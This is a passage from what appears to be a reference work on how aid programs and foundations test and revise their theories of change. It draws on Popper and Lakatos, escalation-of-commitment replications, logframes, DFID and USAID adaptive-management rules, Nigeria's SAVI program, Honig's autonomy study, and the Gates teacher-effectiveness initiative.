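The first revision only explains away the failure. It has no date, nobody has measured awareness, and it would fit attendance that rose, fell or stayed flat.

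The second theory predicts that market days will look different in the clinic's register, which forgetting gives no reason to expect. Staff can check within a week, and if market days look like any other day, the charity should doubt the new theory before it rents a van. This test works only if nobody had noticed the pattern before proposing the theory. If the theory was built around the pattern, staff need to check a different clinic's register.

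Other revisions are harder to classify. Suppose staff divide the 800 families in ten ways and find that the messages seem to have worked for firstborn children. With ten comparisons, one could easily look significant by luck. But the claim also predicts that next year's firstborns will respond, which is new and can be checked. It is worth a cheap test on new families, but not another full year of messages.

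### Seven tests

Popper and Lakatos were writing about science, where a revision doesn't usually need a donor's approval. The seven tests below are this reference's own combination of their ideas with the evaluation practices described earlier. Nobody has checked whether organizations that pass them get better results.

| Test | How a team could fake it | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
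| A dated earlier version exists | Write it afterwards, or keep several and cite the one that fits | Ask for a copy that someone else received at the time |
| It said what would count against it | Choose a result that was never likely, such as attendance below 10 percent | Ask how often a useless program would have passed |
| The team gives evidence for the change | Quote the one interview that fits | Ask for everything the team collected since the last version |
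| The team names the assumption it changed | Name a trivial one ("the messages were too long") | Ask whether the old plan would have worked if only that assumption had been true |
| The team considered rival explanations | List weak ones that are easy to dismiss | Have someone who doubts the program name the strongest rival |
| The new version can fail | Predict what would happen anyway, or set the test for after the next grant | Ask whether the old version predicts the same thing, and compare the dates |
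| Money or staff moved accordingly | Rename a budget line or a job | Compare what people did in a typical week before and after |

The most important test is whether evidence could show that the new version is wrong. If it could, the next round of evidence can still expose a wrong theory that a team adopted for bad reasons. The second most important test is whether the team wrote down, in the earlier version, what would count against it. If they didn't, staff can deny that anything failed without needing an excuse. Neither test is much use without a dated copy of the earlier version.

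The tests on evidence, assumptions and rivals are the easiest to fake, because a good writer can satisfy all three in an afternoon. Moving money is the hardest to fake, but it can still mislead, because a revision made for excellent reasons may only reword a message, which costs almost nothing, and budgets often change for reasons unrelated to evidence.

Evidence Action's 2018 revision does well on these tests. GiveWell had published the effect it expected before the 2017 results came in, so it was hard to call a 4-point rise a success. The researchers considered rival explanations, and Evidence Action stopped raising money for the program. The next trial was designed so that the new version could fail, and it did fail in the new districts.

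The Asia Foundation's 2014 rewrite of its hydropower theory does less well because it fails the tests on changed assumptions and money. The rewrite may still have been a good idea, but when a team fails several of these tests, outsiders have little evidence beyond the team's word that its revision was right.

### Revising too late

In 1976 the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 students at the University of Illinois to make investment decisions for an imaginary company. Some chose which of two divisions should get $10 million, and others learned that another financial officer had already chosen. They all then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. Students gave a division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it was failing. Staw explained this as an attempt to justify their first decision. Researchers call it escalation of commitment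 when people stick with a choice, or invest more in it, as its results get worse.

The finding is famous, but it has not held up well. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people online. This is how much of the $20 million, on average, went to the division that had received the first investment:

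| | Participant had chosen it | Someone else had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Division did well | $11.5 million | $9.0 million |
| Division did badly | $8.4 million | $7.0 million |

People favored their own choice, as in 1976. But they gave less after bad results, not more, and responsibility showed no special effect after a failure. Some of the favoritism may have been sensible. Someone who first chose the consumer division probably thought it was the better business, and might still think so after a few bad years.

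Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tested 365 Polish speakers and found no effect of responsibility. Unlike Staw's students, their participants did not explain their first choice in writing, which could matter if the effect comes from self-justification. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one more attempt, with mixed results.

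All of these experiments used imaginary money. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* notes that almost no studies of personal responsibility have involved real consequences. Organizations like the company Argyris described do persist with failures, but the experiments are weak evidence that they persist mainly because they need to justify past choices. Softened bad news and a donor's expectations could be enough to explain this persistence.

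The evidence on remedies is also thin. One remedy is to give the later decision to someone who did not make the first one. Dunegan tested this in a working organization and found conditional support for it. The reminder charity already does this, at almost no cost, by having its director decide about the messages. Making people accountable for their results, or for how they decide, looks less promising. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* records that a close replication of a well-known study of this remedy did not find the same effects.

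### Revising too often

Regular reviews help an organization notice failure sooner, but they also give it more chances to abandon a theory that is right. Suppose the charity's lobbying theory is sound, and staff review it every three months for two years. At each review there is a 10 percent chance that misleading evidence, such as a discouraging meeting with an official who was having a bad day, convinces them that it has failed. If the eight reviews are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

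1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57

A team that rewrites its theory after every alarm will probably discard a good theory within two years. To keep the chance of any false alarm over those two years to 10 percent, the team would have to keep the chance at each review to about 1.3 percent. Few small charities have enough data to do that.

It is easier to require alarms at two reviews in a row before making a major change. That cuts the two-year risk of an unnecessary change from 57 percent to about 6 percent, but it also delays necessary ones. If the theory is failing and each review has an 80 percent chance of raising an alarm, the average wait rises from 1.25 reviews to 2.8, or by nearly five months. That delay is reasonable when it helps keep a sound lobbying strategy in place, but not when it prolongs a program that may be hurting people.

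The second alarm also has to come from new evidence, not from another talk with the same discouraged official.

A team's last mistake may also affect its next decision. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that how firmly managers stuck with a project depended on whether they had previously persisted with a failing one or dropped a promising one. The charity should therefore set its rule for major changes before the reviews begin.

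### Protecting a young idea

New ideas often fail their first tests for reasons unrelated to whether they are true. If the earth moves around the sun, as Copernicus argued in 1543, nearby stars should seem to shift slightly over the year. Astronomers saw no shift until 1838 because it was too small for earlier instruments to detect. Small samples create the same problem for a charity testing a new program. If it compares 50 families in the program with 50 others, a program with a true effect of 8 points will show no rise about 21 percent of the time.

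Lakatos thought researchers could reasonably protect a "hard core" of central claims. When a prediction fails, they keep the core and change the assumptions around it, which he called the protective belt. *Popper on persisting with problematic theories* (2012) quotes Popper on "the need for some dogmatism", because people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how strong their theories are. The same post reports the philosopher Bartley's objection that no dogmatism is necessary, because researchers can label the theory "problematic" and keep working on it.

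Judging a series of theories too early can also be a mistake. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, argued that research attributing group differences in IQ scores to environment was degenerating. In 1987 James Flynn showed that later generations scored far higher than earlier generations of the same groups, a gain that heredity could not explain.

These examples are somewhat misleading, because people remember the protected ideas that turned out to be right and forget most of the others. Persistence also costs a charity more than it costs an astronomer, since the money could be vaccinating children somewhere else. Bartley's version therefore suits a charity better, as long as it limits how long an idea can stay "problematic" and how much it can cost. For the brick kilns, the charity might write:

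> Until June 30 we will keep counting vaccinated children, but a low count will not end the program. We are protecting the idea that parents will have their children vaccinated if we bring the vaccine to the kilns. We may change the day, the place and the staff, and may spend up to $12,000. We predict that by April 30 at least half the families at two of our four kilns will stay to see the nurse. If a child comes to harm, we will stop at once. The director may extend the deadline once, by three months, and only if the April prediction came true.

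This protects the idea from one kind of evidence for a few months, while the team works out how to deliver the vaccine. The rule about extensions applies Lakatos's standard, because the team can get more time only by making a prediction that comes true. If the prediction fails, the charity can return to the idea later, but it should first have a new reason to think parents will come.

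## Adapting while accountable to a donor: logframes, DFID and USAID

The kiln team can protect its idea until June 30 because the charity chose that date itself. Most aid programs also answer to a donor, who approved a list of targets before the work began. If the reminder charity stops its text messages in October, it has to explain to its donor why it will miss the target for messages sent.

### The logframe

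That target probably comes from a logframe (short for "logical framework"), a table with four rows and four columns. Consultants led by Leon Rosenberg designed it in 1969 for USAID, the US government's aid agency, after finding that many of its project plans were too vague for anyone to tell whether a project had succeeded. USAID adopted it soon afterward, and other donors followed, including DFID, Britain's aid ministry. Here is a logframe for the reminder program:

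| | Objective | Indicator and target | Source of verification | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fewer children get measles | Cases fall by a third in five years | District health records | Families keep vaccinating after the program ends |
| Purpose | More infants come to the measles appointment on time | On-time attendance rises from 50 to 58 percent by June | Clinic registers | The clinic has vaccine |
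| Outputs | Parents receive reminders | 24,000 messages delivered by June | Phone company's records | Parents miss appointments mainly because they forget |
| Activities | Collect phone numbers and send messages | 8,000 numbers collected by March | The charity's files | Parents still use those numbers |

Donors now usually call the goal "impact" and the purpose "outcome". The charity reads the table from the bottom up. If it carries out the activities and the assumption in that row holds, it should produce the outputs. If it produces the outputs and parents do forget, more infants should come on time. Each step is a hypothesis, as Rosenberg's team described it.

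One advantage of the logframe is that it fits on a page, so an official who oversees 50 grants can read one for each, which probably wouldn't be possible with strategy papers. Another is that to fill it in, the charity has to decide what it will count, where the numbers will come from and what it is assuming.

Logframes cause problems when donors treat the targets as promises and forget the assumptions. Outputs, near the bottom of the table, are also the easiest things to count. Dan Honig, who studies aid agencies, reports in Stanford Social Innovation Review that reviewers who examined humanitarian charities' reporting in 2013 found that 38 percent of the indicators measured outputs and only 3 percent measured impact.

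### How a target can punish a team for learning

By October the charity has delivered 14,000 messages. Its test shows that they raise attendance by only 1 point, so the director spends the remaining money on a mobile clinic. By June, on-time attendance in the far villages has risen from 40 to 52 percent.

The donor's reviewer sees in the logframe's outputs row that the charity has delivered 58 percent of the promised messages (14,000 / 24,000), so it has missed its target. The table has no row for mobile clinics. If the last $5,000 of the grant depended on this target, the charity would lose that money for making the right decision. It could have kept the money by sending another 10,000 messages that it knew were useless.

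Many donors agree to change targets, but someone has to request the change, someone at the donor has to defend it, and the contract may need an amendment. *Putting learning at the centre* (Valters, Cummings and Nixon, 2016) points out that contracts and logframes often rest on the presumption that a program that needs to change has failed. Staff then have a reason to hide changes, and the donor learns less about the program than it would have with no target.

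### Ways to loosen the targets

The simplest remedy is to keep the upper rows fixed and let the team change the lower ones. The charity would still be accountable for on-time attendance, measured the same way throughout, but it could replace messages with a mobile clinic without breaking a promise. Borel, Brett and Bryld (2021) report in *Applying Adaptive Theory of Change in Fragile and Conflict Affected Settings* that USAID recommended something similar in 2018. They also describe Action on Climate Today, a £23 million DFID program that helped five South Asian governments plan for climate change. Its logframe had clear outcomes and flexible outputs, so staff could respond to what each government wanted.

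A donor may worry that a team without fixed outputs will stay busy without achieving results. *Adaptive programming in practice* (Derbyshire and Donovan, 2016) describes two other DFID programs that dealt with this by promising how many results they would deliver, but not which ones. LASER, a £4.3 million program on business law in eight countries, agreed with DFID on a menu of "major" and "moderate" results and on how many of each it would deliver. SAVI, a larger program in Nigeria, promised a set number of changes in what state governments did. But a team free to choose its results will tend to choose easy ones.

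Donors can also schedule dates for revising targets. Valters and colleagues suggest decision points every three to six months, with other changes allowed in between. LASER and DFID set payment milestones every six months, and never more than two quarters ahead. In its first two years, LASER amended its overall logframe twice and the separate logframes for its five main countries 11 times. The drawback of this flexibility was that the contract needed an amendment every six months.

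Scheduled revision protects the donor only if the team sets each new target before seeing the result and doesn't lower it to whatever looks achievable. Suppose the charity promises 58 percent attendance and gets 51. If it may then set each year's target one point above the last result, it could reach 52, 53 and 54 percent and report success three years in a row while still falling short of its original promise. The charity should keep the old target in the table next to the new one and report on both.

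A larger change would be accountability for learning, which Valters proposed in his four principles. With Cummings and Nixon, he shows how to build it into a logframe. A program to improve children's reading would normally have a target such as the number of students who complete a summer camp. The revised version replaces it with several trials of different approaches, each with a date for a quick, critical review. The reminder charity's outputs row might then read:

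> By June we will have tried at least two ways of getting infants to the measles appointment, compared the families offered each one with similar families who were not, and moved our money to the one that worked best.

This row would have rewarded the decision that the original one punished.

Learning is harder to audit than a count of messages. A donor who asks for proof of learning will receive well-written case studies, and Valters and colleagues warn that collecting these may miss the point. They suggest that the donor instead examine when a team made its decisions, what information it used and what effect they had. The charity could answer on one page, with its prediction from before the test, the October result, the director's decision and a record of where the money went. The donor should give no credit for a claim to have "learned a great deal about community engagement".

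### How the agencies wrote adaptation into their rules

In 2014, DFID published its Smart Rules, the operating rules for all its programs. According to Derbyshire and Donovan, the rules let programs depart from the usual procedures where this would help them achieve more, as long as DFID could still oversee the work. Each program had a "senior responsible owner", a DFID official who examined the evidence for a proposed change and approved or refused it.

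These officials had to be much more involved than in an ordinary program. LASER's staff spoke to their officials several times a week. By the second year, the two sides had cut the decisions that needed formal approval to three kinds: changes to a country's logframe, additions to the menu of results, and new or revised payment milestones.

USAID called its approach "Collaborating, Learning and Adapting". Staff were supposed to coordinate with others working on the same problem, gather and discuss evidence, and then change their plans. In 2016 the agency wrote this into chapter 201 of its operating policy, where it told its country offices to plan for learning and to review their strategies at set times. In its 2018 guidance, adapting meant changing how a program pursued its objectives, not the objectives themselves. The agency also paid for the developmental evaluation pilots, and in 2016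 it announced a joint program with DFID on monitoring and learning in adaptive programs.

USAID had much less freedom to follow its own advice than DFID did. Honig (2018), in *When Reporting Undermines Performance*, cites an estimate that Congress had specified in advance how the agency must spend almost three-quarters of its budget. Other donors who reviewed USAID found that it had about 200 standard indicators, an improvement on the earlier 500. An office that concluded mothers needed a road more than another training course for nurses could not simply build the road with its health money.

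### What SAVI could change, and who approved it

The State Accountability and Voice Initiative (SAVI) ran from 2008 to 2016 and spent about £32 million. Its designers believed that Nigerian state governments spent money on patronage partly because the people who might demand better services were disorganized and had few political connections. SAVI's staff brought together citizens' groups, journalists and state legislators, and mentored them. They provided small sums for particular activities but gave no grants.

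| What could change | Who decided |
|---|---|
| The issues and partners in each state | SAVI's team in that state, with advice from a central technical team |
| Monthly spending | SAVI's central office, which offset underspending in some states against overspending in others and aimed to stay within 2 percent of its overall forecast |
| Outputs, indicators and yearly targets | SAVI's managers, outside reviewers and DFID, at the annual review |
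| The number of states, the end date and the total budget | DFID, through contract amendments |
| A few long-term impact indicators | Nobody. They stayed the same throughout |

By the end, SAVI was using the 14th official version of its results framework. Some changes were small. For example, according to the copy of one annual review published by FCDO, the ministry that later absorbed DFID, reviewers recommended that work on communication between citizens, the media and government count for 20 percent of the program's output score. It had that weight in the final logframe.

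SAVI began six years before the Smart Rules, so its freedom came from particular officials rather than from a policy. *Towards politically smart, locally led development in Africa* (Booth 2014) calls it a regular DFID program with unusual room to innovate. Derbyshire and Donovan add that it was much smaller than the three DFID programs started alongside it, which gave it some protection from scrutiny. SAVI did not report results systematically until after its 2011 mid-term review.

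At first, SAVI's staff gave a few partners intensive training and helped them campaign for new laws. They came to think that this reached too few people, and that new laws achieved little in a country whose main problem was enforcing existing ones. When SAVI expanded to three more states in 2011 and another two in 2013, its teams worked with wider groups, let them make more of the choices and paid more attention to whether governments kept their promises.

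FCDO's *Project Completion Review* (2016), DFID's final assessment of the program, compares the older and newer states. Panels of experts in each state had rated three institutions on a five-point scale:

| | Five original states | Three states added in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| State legislatures, 2012 to 2015 | 2.65 to 3.33 | 2.18 to 3.03 |
| Citizens' groups, 2012 to 2015 | 2.84 to 3.58 | 1.64 to 2.67 |
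| Media, 2013 to 2015 | 3.14 to 3.49 | 2.54 to 3.13 |

The newer states improved more on all three measures, and at lower cost. The reviewers plausibly took this as a sign that the new approach was better, but the newer states also started from lower scores, which left them more room to improve, and SAVI had become better at hiring staff by then. The reviewers also visited three of the original states to see whether teams there had adopted the new methods, and saw a turnaround in Enugu, limited change in Kaduna and none in Kano.

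### Flexible budgets and tested assumptions

A program can change constantly without anyone questioning its theory. In *The difference between being flexible and adaptive* (Pellini, 2020), an online discussion among aid practitioners, one participant quotes David Booth's complaint that many traditional programs "may 'flex'" when circumstances change "but they do not learn". Another participant says a flexible program can move money among methods the donor has already approved, while an adaptive program starts without an approved route and works out its theory along the way.

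The charity has adapted, in the sense meant here, if it stops the messages because a test showed that parents weren't forgetting. Moving the messages to the following month because a flood closed the road is flexibility. A donor can tell the two apart by asking which assumption the team no longer believes.

Much of what LASER and SAVI describe is flexibility. LASER moved money from its third year to its second because the work was going well, and by the end of the second year its spending forecasts were 98 percent accurate. This was good management, but it did not test any belief about how laws affect business. LASER also used its flexibility to cancel a rigorous impact evaluation that was going badly and spend the money on other work. Cancelling it may have been the right decision, but someone outside a program should have to approve the cancellation of its evaluation.

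SAVI did test one important assumption by accident. Its partners were supposed to become independent, but in Lagos the local team had been paying some of them daily allowances and consultancy fees, which reviewers criticized in 2014. When the team stopped paying, the partners' contact with SAVI fell sharply, which suggests the money had been a large part of what attracted them.

SAVI's indicators would not have shown this. Partners scored their own independence from the program, and the average score rose that year in every state, including Lagos. FCDO also records that SAVI's questionnaire for partners suited its original method of training a few groups, but not the broader networks in the newer states.

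### Honig's study of field discretion

Honig studied whether aid projects do better when headquarters gives field staff more freedom. His data cover more than 9,000 projects by nine aid agencies in 140 countries between 1994 and 2013. Agency staff or evaluators had rated each project's success, and Honig converted the ratings to a six-point scale. He gave each agency an autonomy score from 0 to 1, and used an index of state fragility to measure how unpredictable each country was each year.

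One agency's 4 may be another's 3, so Honig compared each agency's projects only with its other projects. In simplified form, the model is

rating = agency's usual level − *b* × fragility + *c* × fragility × autonomy

He found that *c* is above zero, which means projects suffer less from an unpredictable setting when the agency has more autonomy. For the least autonomous agency, the predicted rating is more than half a point lower at a fragility score of 17 (roughly Nigeria in 2014) than at 7 (roughly Armenia in 2014). For the most autonomous agency, it is only about 0.06 points lower.

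The result held when Honig accounted for whether project staff, the agency's own evaluation unit or an outside firm had rated the project. He also found no sign that the more autonomous agencies avoided difficult countries or sectors.

The study, however, covers only nine agencies, and their autonomy was not randomly assigned. An agency with better staff might both win more freedom from its government and cope better with a crisis. The autonomy score is also indirect, since Honig built it from surveys on matters such as whether donors used recipient governments' own budget and procurement systems. It agrees fairly well with a small survey of aid experts (a correlation of 0.73), but it does not measure whether anyone in the field revised a plan. The study is therefore decent evidence that field discretion helps in unstable places, but only suggestive evidence for adaptive management.

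USAID was not among the nine agencies, so Honig compared it with DFID through case studies. USAID scored 0.36 for autonomy, ranking 30th of the 33 scored agencies, and DFID scored 0.80, ranking second. In the mid-2000s both tried to improve local government in South Africa. USAID's contractors held training sessions and counted who came. DFID placed advisers in town governments for two to three years and let them set their own goals.

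According to Honig, DFID's project was "by no means an overwhelming success" but did considerably better than USAID's. Some officials hardly remembered the USAID project. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of targets, though, because an adviser who stays for two years might well achieve more than a one-day course even under strict targets.

Although Honig argues for discretion, he writes in Stanford Social Innovation Review that targets can work well for tasks that are easy to verify, such as delivering a vaccine. The reminder charity's donor could sensibly hold the charity to a target for the number of children vaccinated, and let its staff decide whom to lobby at the health ministry and when.

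### Evaluations of adaptive programs

The International Rescue Committee, an aid charity, was running two school projects in Sierra Leone when Ebola closed the country's schools in 2014, and the two come close to a natural comparison. One had a flexible funder and gave a lot of freedom to its field staff, who quickly assessed the risks and organized small study groups led by unpaid community teachers. The other was part of the Girls' Education Challenge, a British government fund, and had strict donor conditions and several partners to consult. It stopped field activities for nearly nine months, then restarted with a plan that was soon out of date.

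This is good evidence that flexibility let the first project keep working. Borel and colleagues do not report how much the children in the study groups learned. The number of partners could also explain some of the delay.

The evidence for SAVI is more mixed. In *The SAVI programme in Nigeria*, Booth and Chambers (2014) judged that the programme had revealed untapped potential for change in the country's states. By its end, SAVI had recorded 157 cases in which a state or local government changed a policy or practice after public demand, against a target of 93.

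DFID's reviewers picked 20 of the 157 at random and read the files. Fifteen described a significant change, and 14 contained at least moderate evidence that SAVI had contributed, but only ten met both criteria. If half of all 157 would meet both, SAVI achieved about 79 such changes, below its target of 93. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 47 to 110. The reviewers thought it very likely that SAVI had exceeded the target, because they blamed the gaps mainly on poor record-keeping. They may be right, but their sample does not show it. The program also narrowly missed its targets for all three of the expert ratings.

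A broader evaluation is less encouraging. IMEP's *Performance Evaluation of the DFID Nigeria State Level Programmes* (2017) covers SAVI and three related programs on public finance, schools and health care, which together cost more than £400 million. The evaluators found that all four had adapted their work flexibly to each state and delivered most of their planned outputs. But they found little evidence that children were learning more, that fewer infants or mothers were dying, or that governments had become much more accountable.

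This looks like theory failure, though the evaluators could not tell how much each cause mattered, because they had no adequate comparison group and Nigeria's public finances collapsed in late 2014. One explanation they give is that the designers of the health and education programs underestimated how much depended on the way states managed their staff. An assumption this important could have gone untested for years while the teams adapted everything else. IMEP therefore recommended that DFID identify each program's critical assumptions as early as possible and test them throughout.

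A later account published by Oxfam defends the Nigerian programs, crediting their achievements mainly to their political awareness and adaptability. That could explain their successes, but the programs were also adaptive where they failed.

Adaptive programs also cost more to run. Derbyshire and Donovan acknowledge this but argue that better results justify the extra spending on management. SAVI had planned to spend 20 percent of its budget on administration and spent closer to 30. It is hard to say whether this was worthwhile, because neither LASER nor SAVI had a similar conventional program to compare it with. Derbyshire and Donovan also both worked on the programs they describe.

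### The case for fixed targets

Honig published his research partly because he hoped aid agencies would loosen their controls once they saw the evidence. In 2020 he wrote for the Center for Global Development that "my theory of change was all wrong". He had found that most people at the agencies already understood the problem. They kept their targets because they had to report to politicians, who have good reasons for wanting targets.

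In most public services, the people who use the service can complain to the politicians who pay for it. Aid lacks this connection, because the patients at a British-funded clinic in Kano cannot vote in Britain, and the taxpayers who fund the clinic cannot visit it. A fixed target is a crude substitute for those complaints, but a member of Parliament can understand it and ask why an agency missed it.

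Common targets also make programs comparable. A donor can see which vaccination programs reach the most children for the money if they all count fully vaccinated one-year-olds in the same way, but not if each program defines success for itself and keeps revising the definition. In Nigeria, IMEP's evaluators said that one of the main obstacles to judging the four programs was the lack of a consistent way to define results across them.

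Targets also protect against drift. Honig lists the drawbacks of giving field staff discretion: they can become too close to their partners, pursue their own plans or make mistakes. Valters and colleagues want much more adaptation, but warn that programs may adapt too much, or on weak and selective evidence. SAVI was free to choose its results, and its reviewers said it had mostly worked on "softer" issues that were unlikely to provoke a political backlash.

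These arguments support keeping the outcome and its measure fixed, but are much weaker for outputs. Taxpayers have an interest in whether children get vaccinated, but not in whether the charity sends 24,000 messages. The exception is a program whose outputs have a well-established effect. The measles vaccine works, so counting doses is nearly as good as counting the children protected, and far cheaper.

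### From 2020 to 2026

Neither agency still exists. In June 2020 the British government announced that it would merge DFID with the Foreign Office, and the combined ministry, the FCDO, opened that September. Honig had attributed DFID's autonomy partly to its having its own cabinet minister and a stable budget, and British aid soon lost both. In 2021 Britain cut its aid target from 0.7 to 0.5 percent of national income, and in 2025 it announced a further cut to 0.3 percent by 2027.

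Parts of DFID's Smart Rules outlasted the ministry. The FCDO replaced the rules with its own Programme Operating Framework in 2021 but kept the senior responsible owner and the annual review, so officials still have a way to approve a program's change of course.

The American change was more abrupt. President Trump paused foreign aid in January 2025, and USAID's website went offline in February. In March, after a six-week review, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government was canceling 83 percent of the agency's programs. The State Department took over the remaining programs on July 1. The staff who had trained others in "Collaborating, Learning and Adapting" lost their jobs, as did nearly everyone else at the agency.

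Cuts like these make adaptation harder even in the programs that survive. A team that doesn't know whether it will have money in six months has little reason to start a nine-month test. It will still change its plans, often drastically, but in response to its budget rather than to evidence about its theory. If it drops its weakest activity, an outsider can't tell whether the team had learned that the activity didn't work or had run out of money.

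If Honig is right that autonomy helps in unstable countries, the performance of British projects should have declined more since 2020 in those countries than in stable ones. Researchers could check this against the ratings in the FCDO's annual reviews, but the merger and the budget cuts came so close together that their effects would be hard to separate.

In 2026 the practice survives mostly outside the two agencies that promoted it. The OECD's glossary still defines adaptive management, the Asia Foundation's workbook on Strategy Testing is only two years old, and researchers are following the three large programs in the Pacific. The logframe has survived too. A charity whose donor has no policy on adaptation can still propose its own terms when it signs the grant:

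> We will report on-time attendance every six months, measured the same way each time. We may replace any output if we first tell you what evidence changed our minds and what we now expect to happen. The old target will stay in the table beside the new one.

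## How foundations and charities revise strategies and publish mistakes

The reminder charity has to consult its donor before it replaces an output, but a foundation funded by its own endowment can replace its whole strategy at the next board meeting. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5 percent of their assets each year, but not to show that the money achieved anything.

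The same independence deprives foundations of feedback. A company with a bad theory loses customers and a government can lose an election, but an endowment doesn't shrink when its grants do no good. Grantees usually know the most about a grant's results, but they need next year's money. Tim Brodhead, then head of Canada's McConnell Foundation, called the result "the Dance of Deception", in which nonprofits pretend to have the answer and donors pretend to believe them. The phrase appears in the foreword to Engineers Without Borders Canada's *2017 Failure Report* (2018).

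Suppose a foundation pays for the reminder messages. If grantees report success 95 percent of the time when a program worked and 80 percent of the time when it didn't, a report of success should raise the foundation's confidence that the messages worked from 0.5 to only 0.54. The foundation could pay for an independent evaluation instead, but more than three-quarters of the foundations in one survey had difficulty commissioning evaluations that produced useful lessons, according to an article in Stanford Social Innovation Review.

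### Fixed targets and emergent strategy

In 1999 Michael Porter and Mark Kramer urged foundations to choose a few clear goals, do thorough research, form a hypothesis about how to reach the goals, and learn from the results. This kind of advice became known as strategic philanthropy. Foundations often put it into practice through a multi-year plan with a logic model and measurable targets.

Fifteen years later, Kramer had doubts about this approach. "Strategic Philanthropy for a Complex World", a 2014 article he wrote with John Kania and Patty Russell in Stanford Social Innovation Review, argues that it suits only some problems. The article classes building a hospital as simple because the steps are well understood. Developing a vaccine is complicated because it may take many attempts, but once somebody finds the formula, others can repeat it. Improving a population's health is complex because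 incomes, diet, family life and medical care all affect one another, and what worked in one place may not work in the next.

For complex problems they proposed "emergent strategy", a term from the management professor Henry Mintzberg. The foundation keeps its goal but stops predicting specific outcomes. It develops its strategy with other organizations, looks for helpful changes that are already under way and funds them, and tries to help everyone in the field adapt better.

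Their main example is the Rockefeller Foundation's $42 million initiative to promote impact investing, or investing for social benefit as well as profit. The initiative began in 2008 without a formal theory of change. In the first two years, the foundation spent 70 percent of the money on expanding leading intermediaries, such as the investment fund Acumen. In the last three years, it put 75 percent into research, advocacy and ways for organizations to work together. It also shifted its focus from institutional investors to rich families, who seemed more willing to experiment, and in 2010 it added public policy, which it had overlooked.

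Kania and his coauthors report that $6 billion of new capital went into impact investments over four years, and that three-quarters of the growth "could be tied directly" to Rockefeller. That share, $4.5 billion, would be more than $100 for every dollar the foundation spent. But they also criticize strategic philanthropy for assuming that funders can attribute outcomes to causes. If that is impossible in a complex system, they can't credit Rockefeller with the $4.5 billion either. They picked the example because it went well, and as consultants who had advised hundreds of funders and nonprofits, they stood to gain if foundations wanted help with a new approach.

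Most of the published replies accepted that plans should be flexible. The philanthropy scholar Peter Frumkin thought the article attacked a straw man, a foundation that follows its causal model whatever happens. Caroline Hartnell, writing in the magazine *Alliance*, called the whole affair "a storm in the swimming pool". Jodi Nelson pointed out that people had made the same complaint about the logframe for years and that it was still the standard tool. (This shows that logframes are useful to donors, but not that they describe the world well.) Letts (2014) was puzzled that foundations constrain themselves so much when they have so much independence. Katherine Fulton supported the argument but warned that it only hinted at what it would take to carry it out.

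The two camps are closer than they sound, since Kania and his coauthors still want clear goals and a hypothesis. Testing a theory depends on whether the foundation writes down its predictions before it sees the results. A foundation with an emergent strategy can do this over short periods. In 2008, for example, Rockefeller could have predicted how much pension funds would commit by 2010. Its turn to rich families would then have been a response to a failed prediction, and outsiders could have checked this. Without the prediction, it is hard to tell whether the foundation was revising its theory or following whoever was friendliest.

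### How foundations avoid learning

Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer of the Center for Evaluation Innovation, which advises foundations, have studied why funders with plenty of data often learn little from it. *Eyes Wide Open*, an article they wrote with Patrizi and Thompson, describes three traps.

They call the first "linearity and certainty bias". Staff give the board a neat causal chain and sound surer of it than they are, because boards like to approve confident plans. The second is the "autopilot effect", in which staff concentrate on making grants once the board has approved the strategy and stop asking whether it is right. The third is "indicator blindness", in which staff watch the numbers they chose at the start and don't ask what lies behind them. A foundation that tracked only how many of the reminder charity's messages arrived would have seen nothing wrong until the attendance test.

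Many foundations have collected more data and hired people to manage it. Beer and Coffman (2014), in *How Shortcuts Cut Us Short*, argue that this isn't enough, because people interpret data with the same mental shortcuts as before. They later helped lead a year of experiments with evaluation staff from 14 foundations. The Rockefeller Foundation, whose partners ran the project, says it was based on the premise that access to information does not guarantee learning.

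Research on escalation of commitment shows that some of the psychology behind such arguments has held up badly, but the autopilot effect doesn't depend on that psychology. A program officer with $10 million to give away by December has a deadline for making grants but usually no deadline for reviewing doubts about the strategy. The foundation could fix this by setting a date for that review.

### The Gates Foundation's teaching initiative

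In 2009 the Gates Foundation began the Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching program. It covered three school districts, in Florida, Tennessee and Pennsylvania, and four organizations that ran charter schools (publicly funded but independently managed) in California. The program lasted until 2016 and cost about $575 million, according to the education news site The 74. The foundation spent more than $200 million of that (Wan, 2018, *The Gates Foundation Spent $200M+ Trying to Improve Teacher Performance*), and school systems and other funders paid the rest.

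*Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018) describes the aim as dramatically improving student outcomes by giving more students effective teachers. Each site would rate its teachers using growth in their students' test scores and classroom observations. According to the American Institutes for Research's *The Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching*, sites would use the ratings to make staffing decisions and to match training to each teacher's weaknesses. They would also offer the best teachers more pay and senior roles so that those teachers would stay and help their colleagues improve. RAND, a research institute, adds that the foundation cared most about high school graduation and college attendance among low-income minority students.

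The foundation asked RAND and the American Institutes for Research to evaluate the program. Their researchers compared students at the seven sites with students at similar schools in the same states. The sites had not been chosen by lot, so they could have differed from the other schools in ways the researchers missed. The 74 and THE Journal's *Gates 'Effective Teaching' Initiative Delivers Few Benefits in Face of Failures* (2018) report what they found at each link:

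| Expected | Found |
|---|---|
| Ratings would separate strong teachers from weak ones | Almost all teachers got high ratings |
| Sites would hire better teachers | No discernible change in how effective new teachers were |
| Training would improve teaching | Teachers thought it was useful |
| Low-income minority students would get more effective teachers | No increase in their access to such teachers |
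| Students would do better | No improvement in outcomes such as graduation rates |

The researchers concluded that the Gates Effective Teaching Initiative "did not achieve its goals". *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes*, a 2018 post on Jay P. Greene's Blog, calls this summary too kind because the results in the report were generally "null to negative".

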